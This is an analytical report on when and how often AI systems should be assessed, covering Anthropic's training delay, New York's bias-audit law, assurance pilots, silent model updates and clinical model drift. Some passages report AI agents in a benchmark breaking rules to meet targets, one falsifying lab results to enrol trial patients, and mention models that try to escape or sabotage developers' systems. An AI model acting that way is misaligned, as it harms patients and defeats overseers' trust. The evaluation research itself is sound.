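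Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay, which had called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development.

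### Checks before training

Before pretraining, an assessor has no model to test but can still examine how well the company protects its model weights, whether its safety methods worked on the previous model and what it expects the new one to be able to do. Amodei gave a reason of this kind for the delay. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

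METR's sample framework shows how a company could make such a check routine. One of its risk tiers covers models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company must have strong protection against theft before it develops a model at that tier, but it needs identity checks on customers only before release. This order makes sense because thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, while customers get access only at release. Its weakness is that the company has to forecast the model's abilities before developing it. If the model reaches the tier unexpectedly, its weights will exist before the protection is in place.

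Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because good AI systems may be among the best defences against dangerous ones. A check that delays every careful developer would also delay those defences.

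The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, longer than any American lead would allow, and that developers should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. The group's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference between that estimate and six weeks.

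Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That is a fair criticism of the case against a longer pause. But the estimate of two to three days is a poor measure of a check before training, because the check's value depends mainly on what the company fixes in the meantime. If Anthropic fixes a serious security flaw before January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. An outsider could judge this only by knowing which standard the company set and whether the company met it.

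Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, might be able to find out. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check security before a training run and watch how staff use a new model, without waiting for a release. But they would also see the same colleagues every day, so the concerns about an early auditor's independence apply to them too.

### The EU's research exemption

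It is disputed whether EU law covers this early work. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

The exemption has a sound purpose. Most experiments never become products, and if researchers had to satisfy a regulator before each one, they would run fewer of them, including experiments on safety. But the exemption rests on the assumption that work inside a laboratory affects nobody outside it. That assumption is false once an agent reaches another organisation's computers, whether or not its developers meant to run a real-world test.

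Other texts point towards a wider reading. Under Commission guidelines quoted by METR, a model's life begins when the large pretraining run starts, and the developer must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. According to Recital 97 of the Act, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Code allows signatories to proceed with the "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and its glossary expressly includes use by the developer. However, release is still the only fixed date for a full assessment.

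One way to reconcile these texts is to read them as allowing the Commission, once a developer sells a model, to ask how it assessed the risks during training and internal use. That would give the developer a reason to test early and keep records. This reading would do much less about a model that is never sold, to which the exemption applies most strongly.

### Two weeks before internal use

The case for a check is stronger before internal use than before training, because the model then exists and can be tested. Engineers may let it run code, read confidential files or work on its successor, and a fault in that work could spread long before release. The Code's list of "insider threats" includes models that try to escape or sabotage their developer's systems, as well as dishonest staff.

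The main objection is that developers learn about a model by using it, and a ban on all internal use would also stop testers. Anthropic's rule avoids this by delaying only the model's use in research into more capable AI, so testers can work during the 14 days. That is only half the Code's figure for a full evaluation, so the wait suits light tests and a first look for dangerous behaviour better than a thorough outside assessment.

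How much the wait slows research also depends on how often the company finishes a new model. If it finishes one every two months, a 14-day wait would keep researchers from using the newest model for 12 weeks of the year. They could still use the previous model during those weeks, so they would lose only the newer model's advantages over it. The company would also need a rule for extending the wait if the tests found a problem. Without one, researchers could start using the model the morning after a problem was found on the thirteenth day.

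## What compliance studies, interviews and pilots show

New York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish a summary of each audit, which makes it a good place to check whether organisations carry out required assessments on time. Even there, someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer skipped it, is late with it, or paid for it and kept the result private. Reminders might help with late audits, and a public register might help with unpublished ones, but a regulator can find skipped audits only by asking employers what software they use.

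### The first months in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports an early search for these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

| Employers | Number | Audit report found | Notice to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
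| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some had no automated tool and the law leaves employers to decide whether the tool they have is covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where a missing report is evidence of neither compliance nor a breach. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

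The students probably missed some documents, since the letters to employers uncovered two more audits. They also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample overrepresents professional jobs.

The evidence of unpublished audits comes mainly from auditors. In interviews for a companion study, several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began.

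Employers have a reason to hold back bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that used the published audit as evidence could cost much more. The pattern fits selective publication but doesn't prove it, because auditors know only their own clients and the researchers never saw the withheld reports.

### The second year's audits

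Researchers needed a longer period to see whether employers repeat the audit every year. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a 2024 report.

Some of the other 12 were probably late, but perhaps not all. An employer that completed its audit in December 2023 could rely on it until December 2024, after the search had ended. Others may have stopped using the tool or kept the new audit private. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so later readers can't tell whether there was a gap between the two audits.

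An audit done on time may also add little if it reuses old data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous reports. If the New York hospital described earlier reused its data, its January 2028 audit would cover the same scores as its January 2027 audit. The ratio for women would again be 0.90, and the audit would not cover the model that the supplier had retrained in March.

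The requirement to audit before first use is just as hard to check. Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. Without it, readers can't tell whether the audit came before first use. Without version numbers, it was also hard to tell whether a new ratio reflected a change in the tool.

Some gaps are almost impossible to repair by the time an auditor arrives. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was unknown for some applicants, and an employer can hardly go back to people it rejected months ago and ask. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* score above the median, and another *x* applicants have no recorded sex. If all of those *x* belong to the group, its true scoring rate lies between these limits:

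s / (a + x) ≤ scoring rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the hospital's first audit, 188 of 400 women (47%) scored above the median. If the auditor had left out another 100 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, women's actual rate could be between 38% (188/500) and 58% (288/500). If the median and the men's rate of 52% stayed the same, the impact ratio could be between 0.72 and 1.11.

If all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios the researchers could examine might have been below 0.8. That is unlikely, and the researchers offer the limits only as an illustration. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. The hospital could avoid much of this uncertainty by inviting applicants to give their background information when they apply, long before it hires an auditor.

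Other audits met the formal requirement with data that contained no information about real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some auditors generated the scores at random.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the early results, but it does not prove that the tools had become less fair since the students' search, because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of a dozen ratios is low.

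### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, covering the two years to June 2025. State auditors interviewed officials, examined documents and made test calls to the city's hotline. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

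The department also didn't routinely check whether employers renewed their audits each year, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches the law firm's on the main findings. So for two years the city would probably have learned of a lapsed audit only through a complaint, and most of the test complaints were misdirected.

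The 17 problems are potential violations that the city has not confirmed. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The findings therefore don't cover employers with no public audit, including any that ignored the law entirely.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will monitor annual renewals, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department received very few complaints and had not investigated why.

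The law covers city agencies as well as private employers. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit found the city relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. An agency that fails to report a hiring tool is also unlikely to have it audited as the law requires.

### US agencies after the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 US federal agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for high-impact systems. Agencies that had met the requirements included NASA and the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs. Others still had a few steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether.

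Around the time of the deadline, several agencies changed their public inventories and in some cases removed the "high-impact" label from systems, FedScoop reports. Removing the label also removes the duty to test and assess the system, so a missing assessment no longer counts as overdue. The new classification may be right, since an agency could have been too cautious the first time, but an agency that removes the label just as an assessment is due should publish its reason.

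The survey relies on what agencies told a reporter, not on an inspection of their tests. An agency that used a waiver could also truthfully say it complied without having tested a particular system. A count of the systems that agencies had tested, assessed, waived or reclassified would be more useful than a count of the agencies that considered themselves compliant.

An agency can also complete an assessment without publishing it. The Labor Department keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository" and reviews it on an ongoing basis, according to FedScoop. The department may have good security reasons for this, but outsiders can't check whether staff completed the form before or after a system went live.

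Canadian departments must publish their assessments before a system goes into production, which should make the order easier to check. Checking it requires knowing when each assessment was published and when the system first affected a client. A count of published assessments can't show which departments published on time. Departments also had until June 2026 to make existing systems comply, so an assessment that came several years after launch may still have been on time.

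### What outsiders lack when they arrive

Most New York employers with automated hiring tools rent them from suppliers. Wright and colleagues note that these employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the training data or the software's inner workings. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's firm built software to automate the city's audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they describe similar difficulties, including data requirements and data reliability.

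Some organisations don't want third-party assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. Most knew only of internal or proprietary processes, or of outside tools that support internal ones. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, saying that internal teams know the business and the system better. The researchers found the six partly through their own professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common this attitude is.

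### A framework tried on two projects

Kim and colleagues also designed a framework for outside assessors. It includes a responsibility matrix, which shows how much responsibility each of six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) has at each stage of the lifecycle, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. Assessors can use the matrix to decide whom to question about what. For the CV tool, they might ask the council's head of recruitment why the council wanted it, and the supplier's engineers where the training data came from.

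The assessors then collect documents, code and data, and grade each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They give separate grades for how the team worked and for what it produced. They can also conclude that they did not get enough access to judge.

The researchers tried the framework on two real projects:

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing assistance tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private firm | Public agency |
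| Stage when the assessors arrived | Already decommissioned | Testing and validation |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7 |
| End-users among them | None | 3 |
| Example of a problem found | Leaders pushed for AI with little evidence that it was feasible | An end-user had no way to learn what effects the tool had |

The document-tagging project is the main argument for involving an assessor early. One of its designers said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", because it had not consulted the intended users properly at the start. Users responded badly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. An assessor who had spoken to users before development might have saved the firm the cost of building it.

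Early interviews would also have reached people before they left or forgot what had happened. Both projects had lost staff, and three successive development teams had worked on the housing tool. One of the tool's users struggled to answer questions about stages that had ended long before.

This is weaker evidence for early assurance than it may seem. Kim and colleagues examined the tagging tool after it had failed, and they can't show that leaders so eager to do something with AI would have listened to an assessor. They also used interviews from that project to design the framework, so the framework's success in finding the project's problems is hardly an independent test. Because they collected no data, performance results or documentation from either project, the part of the framework that grades results is largely untested.

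Reactions to the framework were mostly favourable. The six experts saw a ten-minute presentation and generally considered it comprehensive and easy to learn, although one found it too high-level. Some wanted it changed to suit companies that build on another firm's model, as the supplier of the CV tool does. Participants also said that real projects blend stages or return to earlier ones. An end-user of the housing tool, who had no technical background, was unsure whether they had helped and doubted that people who need housing would understand the questions.

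Kim and colleagues would ideally have assessors return after every stage. Where money is short, they think assurance may be most valuable at the beginning, when the organisation decides what problem the system should solve. That advice can help an organisation avoid building a tool nobody wants, but it would have done little for the New York hospital, whose tool became less fair after an update. Early interviews could not have revealed that change.

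### Singapore's live applications

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a larger trial, which began in February 2025 and paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in a beta version or with a limited group of users. The foundation had excluded proofs of concept, so the pilot can't show whether earlier testing would have worked better, or how often organisations normally wait until after launch.

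The testers reported these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited technical access | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security | 5 |
| No detailed record of the application's intermediate steps | 4 |
| Access to subject experts | 4 |
| Different results when repeating a test | 3 |

Developers could prevent some of these problems before a tester arrives. At Changi General Hospital, an application extracted facts from medical reports and recommended follow-up for the patient. Testers checked the extracted facts separately from the recommendation, which helped them locate the source of an error. This required access to the intermediate steps, which developers can provide more easily while building an application than after finishing it.

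Many of the pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took much of that time, and most testers then ran only a few hundred cases. With 300 independent cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 100 at least once, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000.

Finding rare faults takes far more test cases than even some specialists suggest. Catching a fault that affects one in 10,000 prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many gives only a 63% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Two of the testing firms did run tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. A supplier that wants such tests before launch needs to arrange automated access well in advance.

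One of the applications, MIND Interview's software for screening job candidates, resembled the CV tool. The testing firm Fairly examined it using impact ratios by sex and race, the same measure as in New York. The organisers could learn how the testers worked, but they deliberately did not ask for the results of any test, so they could not learn how many applications had serious faults or whether anyone fixed them.

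The participants advised involving subject experts early and deciding what the main risks are before choosing tests. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they also ask for testing to become an integral part of development. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that the foundation and its parent agency followed the pilot with a permanent programme in July 2025. The programme's latest cohort had 13 pairs and included a hiring agent and a job-matching system, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

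### Who takes part, and what they bring

Australia's pilot of its draft impact assessment tool involved systems at a much earlier stage. Most were exploratory and only a handful were in production, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Most participants chose simple, low-risk uses, so many assessments ended after the opening sections, before the longer part for riskier systems.

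The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that about 70% of survey responses described the questions as clear. More than half said the draft tool helped participants manage risks that their agencies' existing processes would have missed. But participants found the risk assessment difficult, and many of those who praised the tool had probably completed only the easier part.

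The organisers' rules and the participants' choices largely determined which systems entered each pilot, so the pilots do not show that Australians assess systems early and Singaporeans late.

Volunteers are also likely to cooperate more than other organisations. A supplier that never wanted a tester would probably share less, so the five Singaporean applications with confidentiality problems are better read as a minimum. The studies of New York's law include unwilling employers, but researchers could see only what those employers chose to post.

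Even so, assessors in both New York and Singapore found that information they needed was gone or that nobody had collected it. The New York auditors' clients needed an audit to comply with the law, while the Singapore testers' clients had volunteered, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the problem. A buyer can reasonably act on this now by deciding, before the tool goes live, what an assessor will need.

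There is much less evidence that an early outside assessment prevents harm, because none of these studies compared similar systems assessed at different times. A government could arrange such a comparison when many councils plan to buy the same kind of tool. It could send outside assessors to a randomly chosen half of the councils before they sign the contract, and to the rest after installation. Researchers could then compare what the councils changed, how much the changes cost and how applicants fared.

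## How long a test result stays true

Any assessment result describes one version of a system under the conditions at the time, as far as the available tests could show. Suppose a properly conducted audit finds in June that the CV tool treats men and women alike. A year later, that finding could be misleading because the tool has changed, the conditions have changed, or newer tests can detect differences that the earlier ones missed. Each of these calls for a different repeat check.

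| What has happened since June | Example | Suitable repeat check |
|---|---|---|
| The system has changed | The supplier has adopted a new language model | The June test on the same stored applications, before release |
| The data or users have changed | Applicants have started to write their CVs with AI | The June measures on recent applications |
| Testing has improved | Researchers have found that such tools infer career breaks from the dates of qualifications | The new test on the unchanged tool |

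A check that detects one cause can miss the others. Rerunning the stored applications would expose a fault in a new model but not a change in the people who apply. Results on recent applications would reflect both. If the gap between men and women widens on recent applications but not on the stored ones, the applicants have probably changed, not the tool. Neither check would reveal a fault that the June test could not have detected.

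### When the system changes

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to changes in language models by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions were openly labelled as different. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether a model sold under a fixed version name stays the same.

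Chauvin and colleagues tested that by sending the single letter "x" every hour, for more than four months, to 189 hosted models at 10 providers. Language models produce text one fragment, or token, at a time, and some hosting services return the probabilities behind each choice. The researchers recorded these for the first token of each reply. Because the probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, the researchers compared averages over consecutive days and counted a change only when the difference was far outside the model's usual variation.

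There were 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observing hosted models, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes came at random and at the same rate everywhere, 19% of hosted models would change within three months, 35% within six months and 58% within a year. But the rate differed a great deal between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per model per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per model per year.

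No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method works only where a service returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable models on one large gateway did. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or measure whether the answers got worse. So 0.86 is a rate of detectable changes, while the audit-interval model described earlier uses the rate of changes that invalidate an audit.

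The method is more useful as an alarm. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, while running a 100-question test every hour would cost $332. The supplier of the CV tool could keep the hourly checks running and repeat its bias test when they raised an alarm.

Customers who use a general model name instead of a fixed version are likely to see more frequent changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall also scored nine AI companies on what they disclose about updates. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety report describes. A single rater did the scoring, and the scores measure disclosure, so they can't show how often the models in use differed from the tested ones.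 One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, which suggests that linking a served model to its safety report is technically feasible.

Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the type of change. A large shift in abilities, or in what the model refuses to do, would require full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a public log entry. They give thresholds only as illustrations.

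An update that improves a model overall can still make it get some cases wrong that it used to get right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive models on judging whether a search result fits a query, a task somewhat like matching a CV to a vacancy. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly, and Llama 3 misjudged 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 judged correctly. By those figures, for every 1,000 cases Llama 3 got right, Llama 3.1 got about 1,193 right but missed 67 of the original 1,000. The losses generally shrank in later versions.

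An average score would show only the improvement. If the 67 new errors mostly concerned applicants with career breaks, the tool would be more accurate overall but would have a new discrimination problem. The supplier also couldn't safely retest only the cases where the model had low confidence. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines five updates within model families on six benchmarks and finds that no single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicts which answers will get worse. It is safer to rerun the whole stored set and compare the results case by case.

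*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers test model updates themselves, using automatic gates that block an updated model until it meets their own standards for safety and performance. These gates only work if the customer can keep using the old version until the new one passes. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, the customer is already using the new version by the time anyone can test it.

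Safety results don't reliably carry over to a new version of a model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with their predecessors in simulated workplaces, where breaking a rule could help the model reach a target. The rate of serious violations was higher in four of the newer models and lower in five. Each newer model had at most 80 runs, so small differences could be due to chance, and the researchers warn that the rates don't estimate how often real incidents occur. Still, the comparison gives a buyer little reason to assume that a newer model is at least as safe as the one an assessor tested.

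### When conditions change

Since January 2019, the US Veterans Health Administration has used an algorithm to estimate which patients will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated every year's scores with the algorithm's original formula, so updates cannot explain the differences below. The percentages are calculated from their results for patients in roughly the top tenth of risk, whom the algorithm flags.

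| | December 2018, just before release | December 2019 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Share of those veterans whom the algorithm had flagged | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| Share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |

The positive predictive value, shown in the last row, fell by more than a fifth in two years. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 and associated the later decline mainly with the pandemic. But most of the fall had already occurred in the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes ran only to March 2020, so the pandemic can hardly explain all of it. The data come from one health system, and they include only one score per patient per year, so they cannot show in which month the decline began.

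The fall in this score doesn't mean that the algorithm had become worse at finding patients in need. Because it always flags about the same share of veterans, three quantities determine the result:

positive predictive value = share of cases flagged × frequency of cases ÷ share of veterans flagged

If the algorithm had kept flagging 47.4% of cases while their frequency fell to 2.97%, the predictive value would have dropped to 14.1%, so the rarer outcome is enough to explain the whole decline. The number of cases the algorithm missed fell by about 28,000, or a quarter, between the first and last columns. This doesn't prove that veterans' health improved, because some may have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

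A change in a score is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk, because risk also depends on how many people an error affects and what happens to them. Among flagged patients who received a palliative care visit, the share who were neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Because of these extra false alarms, officials who used the number of flagged patients to judge palliative care were relying on a less accurately selected group.

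For another hospital model, one score barely changed in live use while another fell by about half. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports on a tool that predicts deaths in hospital. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, was 0.87 in older data and 0.86 in live use. Its AUPRC, which depends on how common deaths are, fell from 0.29 to 0.14, but the death rate had also fallen, from 3.0% to 1.6% of patients. Random guessing would have given an AUPRC of about 0.03 in the older data and 0.016 in live use, so the model went from roughly ten times better than guessing to nine times better.

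A score can also stay steady despite a real problem. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or the thresholds for acting on their results. The table gives the AUROC and then the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. When it is lower, the model's high estimates tend to be too high and its low estimates too low.

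| System | Before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82; 1.01 | 0.81; 0.88 | 0.78; 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80; 0.99 | 0.79; 0.86 | 0.75; 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84; 1.02 | 0.83; 0.93 | 0.82; 0.85 |
| Outcomes after a scan | 0.86; 1.03 | 0.83; 0.95 | 0.79; 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the ranking of patients hardly changed in the first six months, but the estimated risks had already become unreliable. This matters wherever staff act on scores above a fixed threshold. If the council interviews every applicant the CV tool gives at least a 70% chance of being suitable, the tool could keep ranking applicants in the right order and still send the wrong number to interview.

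Missing and late data were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. They were also visible immediately, whereas the true outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. The council would have to wait much longer to learn whether its new employees were good at their jobs, so it should also count the CVs that the tool fails to read properly.

Kopanitsa's study has a single author and covers one healthcare organisation, whose systems he doesn't identify. He also left out systems that their owners had retrained or adjusted, so the results describe what can happen when nobody intervenes. The drop between the validation data and the first months of use may partly reflect a difference between test data and ordinary practice that already existed on the first day.

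An unchanged model doesn't always get worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports monthly checks, over a year in Amsterdam, of a model that predicts blood culture results. Its average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of earlier tests, and no month fell outside the limits calculated for normal variation, although hospital admissions and COVID-19 rules changed. But the model ran in the background, so doctors couldn't see its predictions or change their behaviour in response. With about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, so a modest decline would have been hard to notice.

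### When a better test finds an old fault

A new test can overturn a reassuring result even if the system and its users stay the same. Most earlier safety tests for AI agents checked whether the agents refused harmful requests or completed difficult tasks. Li and colleagues instead gave agents a legitimate task and a target they could reach only by breaking a rule. In one case, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them eligible. Nine of the twelve models committed serious violations in at least a quarter of their runs. An assessor who had tested only for refusals could have reported accurate results for every model without finding these violations.

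Medical device recalls provide a longer record of faults found after approval. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with its recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That figure counts a device once for each of its recalls, so it isn't the share of recalled devices that were recalled within a year.

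The study's estimates of how many devices avoid any recall are better for judging timing. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance. Among devices not yet recalled, the rate then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

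A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers recalled 43 after a median of 458 days. The raw figures were similar to those of Lee and colleagues, with recalls for 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But after adjustment for other characteristics, a typical device's estimated risk of recall in its first year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Where information about clinical studies was missing, the estimated rate of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

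*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* gives a similar median of 1.2 years, but it covers the same 903 devices, so it adds no independent support. Lee and colleagues also drew on the FDA's list, so most of their devices are probably the same. Across these studies, devices that were clinically tested before approval seem to have fewer recalls, but it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the testing. Ren and colleagues found that recalls were more strongly associated with products that combine software and hardware, which have more parts that can fail.

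Recall dates also don't reliably show when a fault began. A fault in the original design exists from the first day of use, but someone has to notice it, report it and persuade the manufacturer to act before there is a recall. If a device is recalled after 458 days, such a fault could have exposed patients for the whole period. If an update on day 400 had introduced the fault, they would have been exposed for 58 days, and the cause would be a change to the system rather than an inadequate early test. People may also find faults sooner in widely used devices. A device without a recall may still have a fault, or its manufacturer may have fixed one through a software update without calling it a recall.

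### How often to repeat a check

The measurements support retesting a system when it changes. Although changes averaged 0.86 a year, a yearly test would be too infrequent for some providers' models and unnecessary for others. The cheap alarm for detecting changes suits both, but it needs an occasional scheduled test as backup because it had trouble detecting one light form of retraining in laboratory trials.

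A first check for changed conditions within three months of launch seems sensible. Kopanitsa found that the calibration slope had fallen by an average of 0.08 by then, while the AUROC had barely changed. After that, the interval depends mainly on how quickly useful cases accumulate. A hospital network with millions of patients can run an informative check every month, while a small council needs longer to avoid the false alarms described earlier. A sudden event, such as a pandemic or a new application form, justifies an extra check regardless of the schedule.

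Some faults survive approval, so a system needs closer attention at the start. But a single review after a year would be too early to catch most of these faults, because more than half of the recalls that Ren and colleagues counted came later. New test methods don't appear on a fixed schedule, so an assessor has to follow the research and retest when a relevant method is published.

Studies that audit similar AI systems at different intervals and count the harm each schedule prevents are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest equivalent, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021), compares schedules for updating a model. It used records of 10,948 lung transplants from 2010 to 2015 to simulate updates every three months, six months, year and two years. It measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the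 predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

Without updates, the score was 0.118 (lower is better). Small corrections to the overall level of predicted risk lowered it to 0.113 when made every three or six months, and to 0.114 when made every one or two years. Updating every three months instead of every two years therefore improved the score by only 0.001. The abstract reports that more frequent updating worked better whatever the method, but the detailed results contradict this for complete refits. Refitting every three months left the score at 0.118, the same as without updates, while refitting less often lowered it to 0.114. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths for re-estimating 15 parameters, so the model was probably fitting noise.

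*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that the best updating method in earlier studies depended on factors such as the amount of new data and how often the outcome occurred. Frequent audits can't directly damage a model as frequent updates can, because an audit doesn't alter the model. But they can prompt a supplier to change the model in response to a difference that arose by chance.

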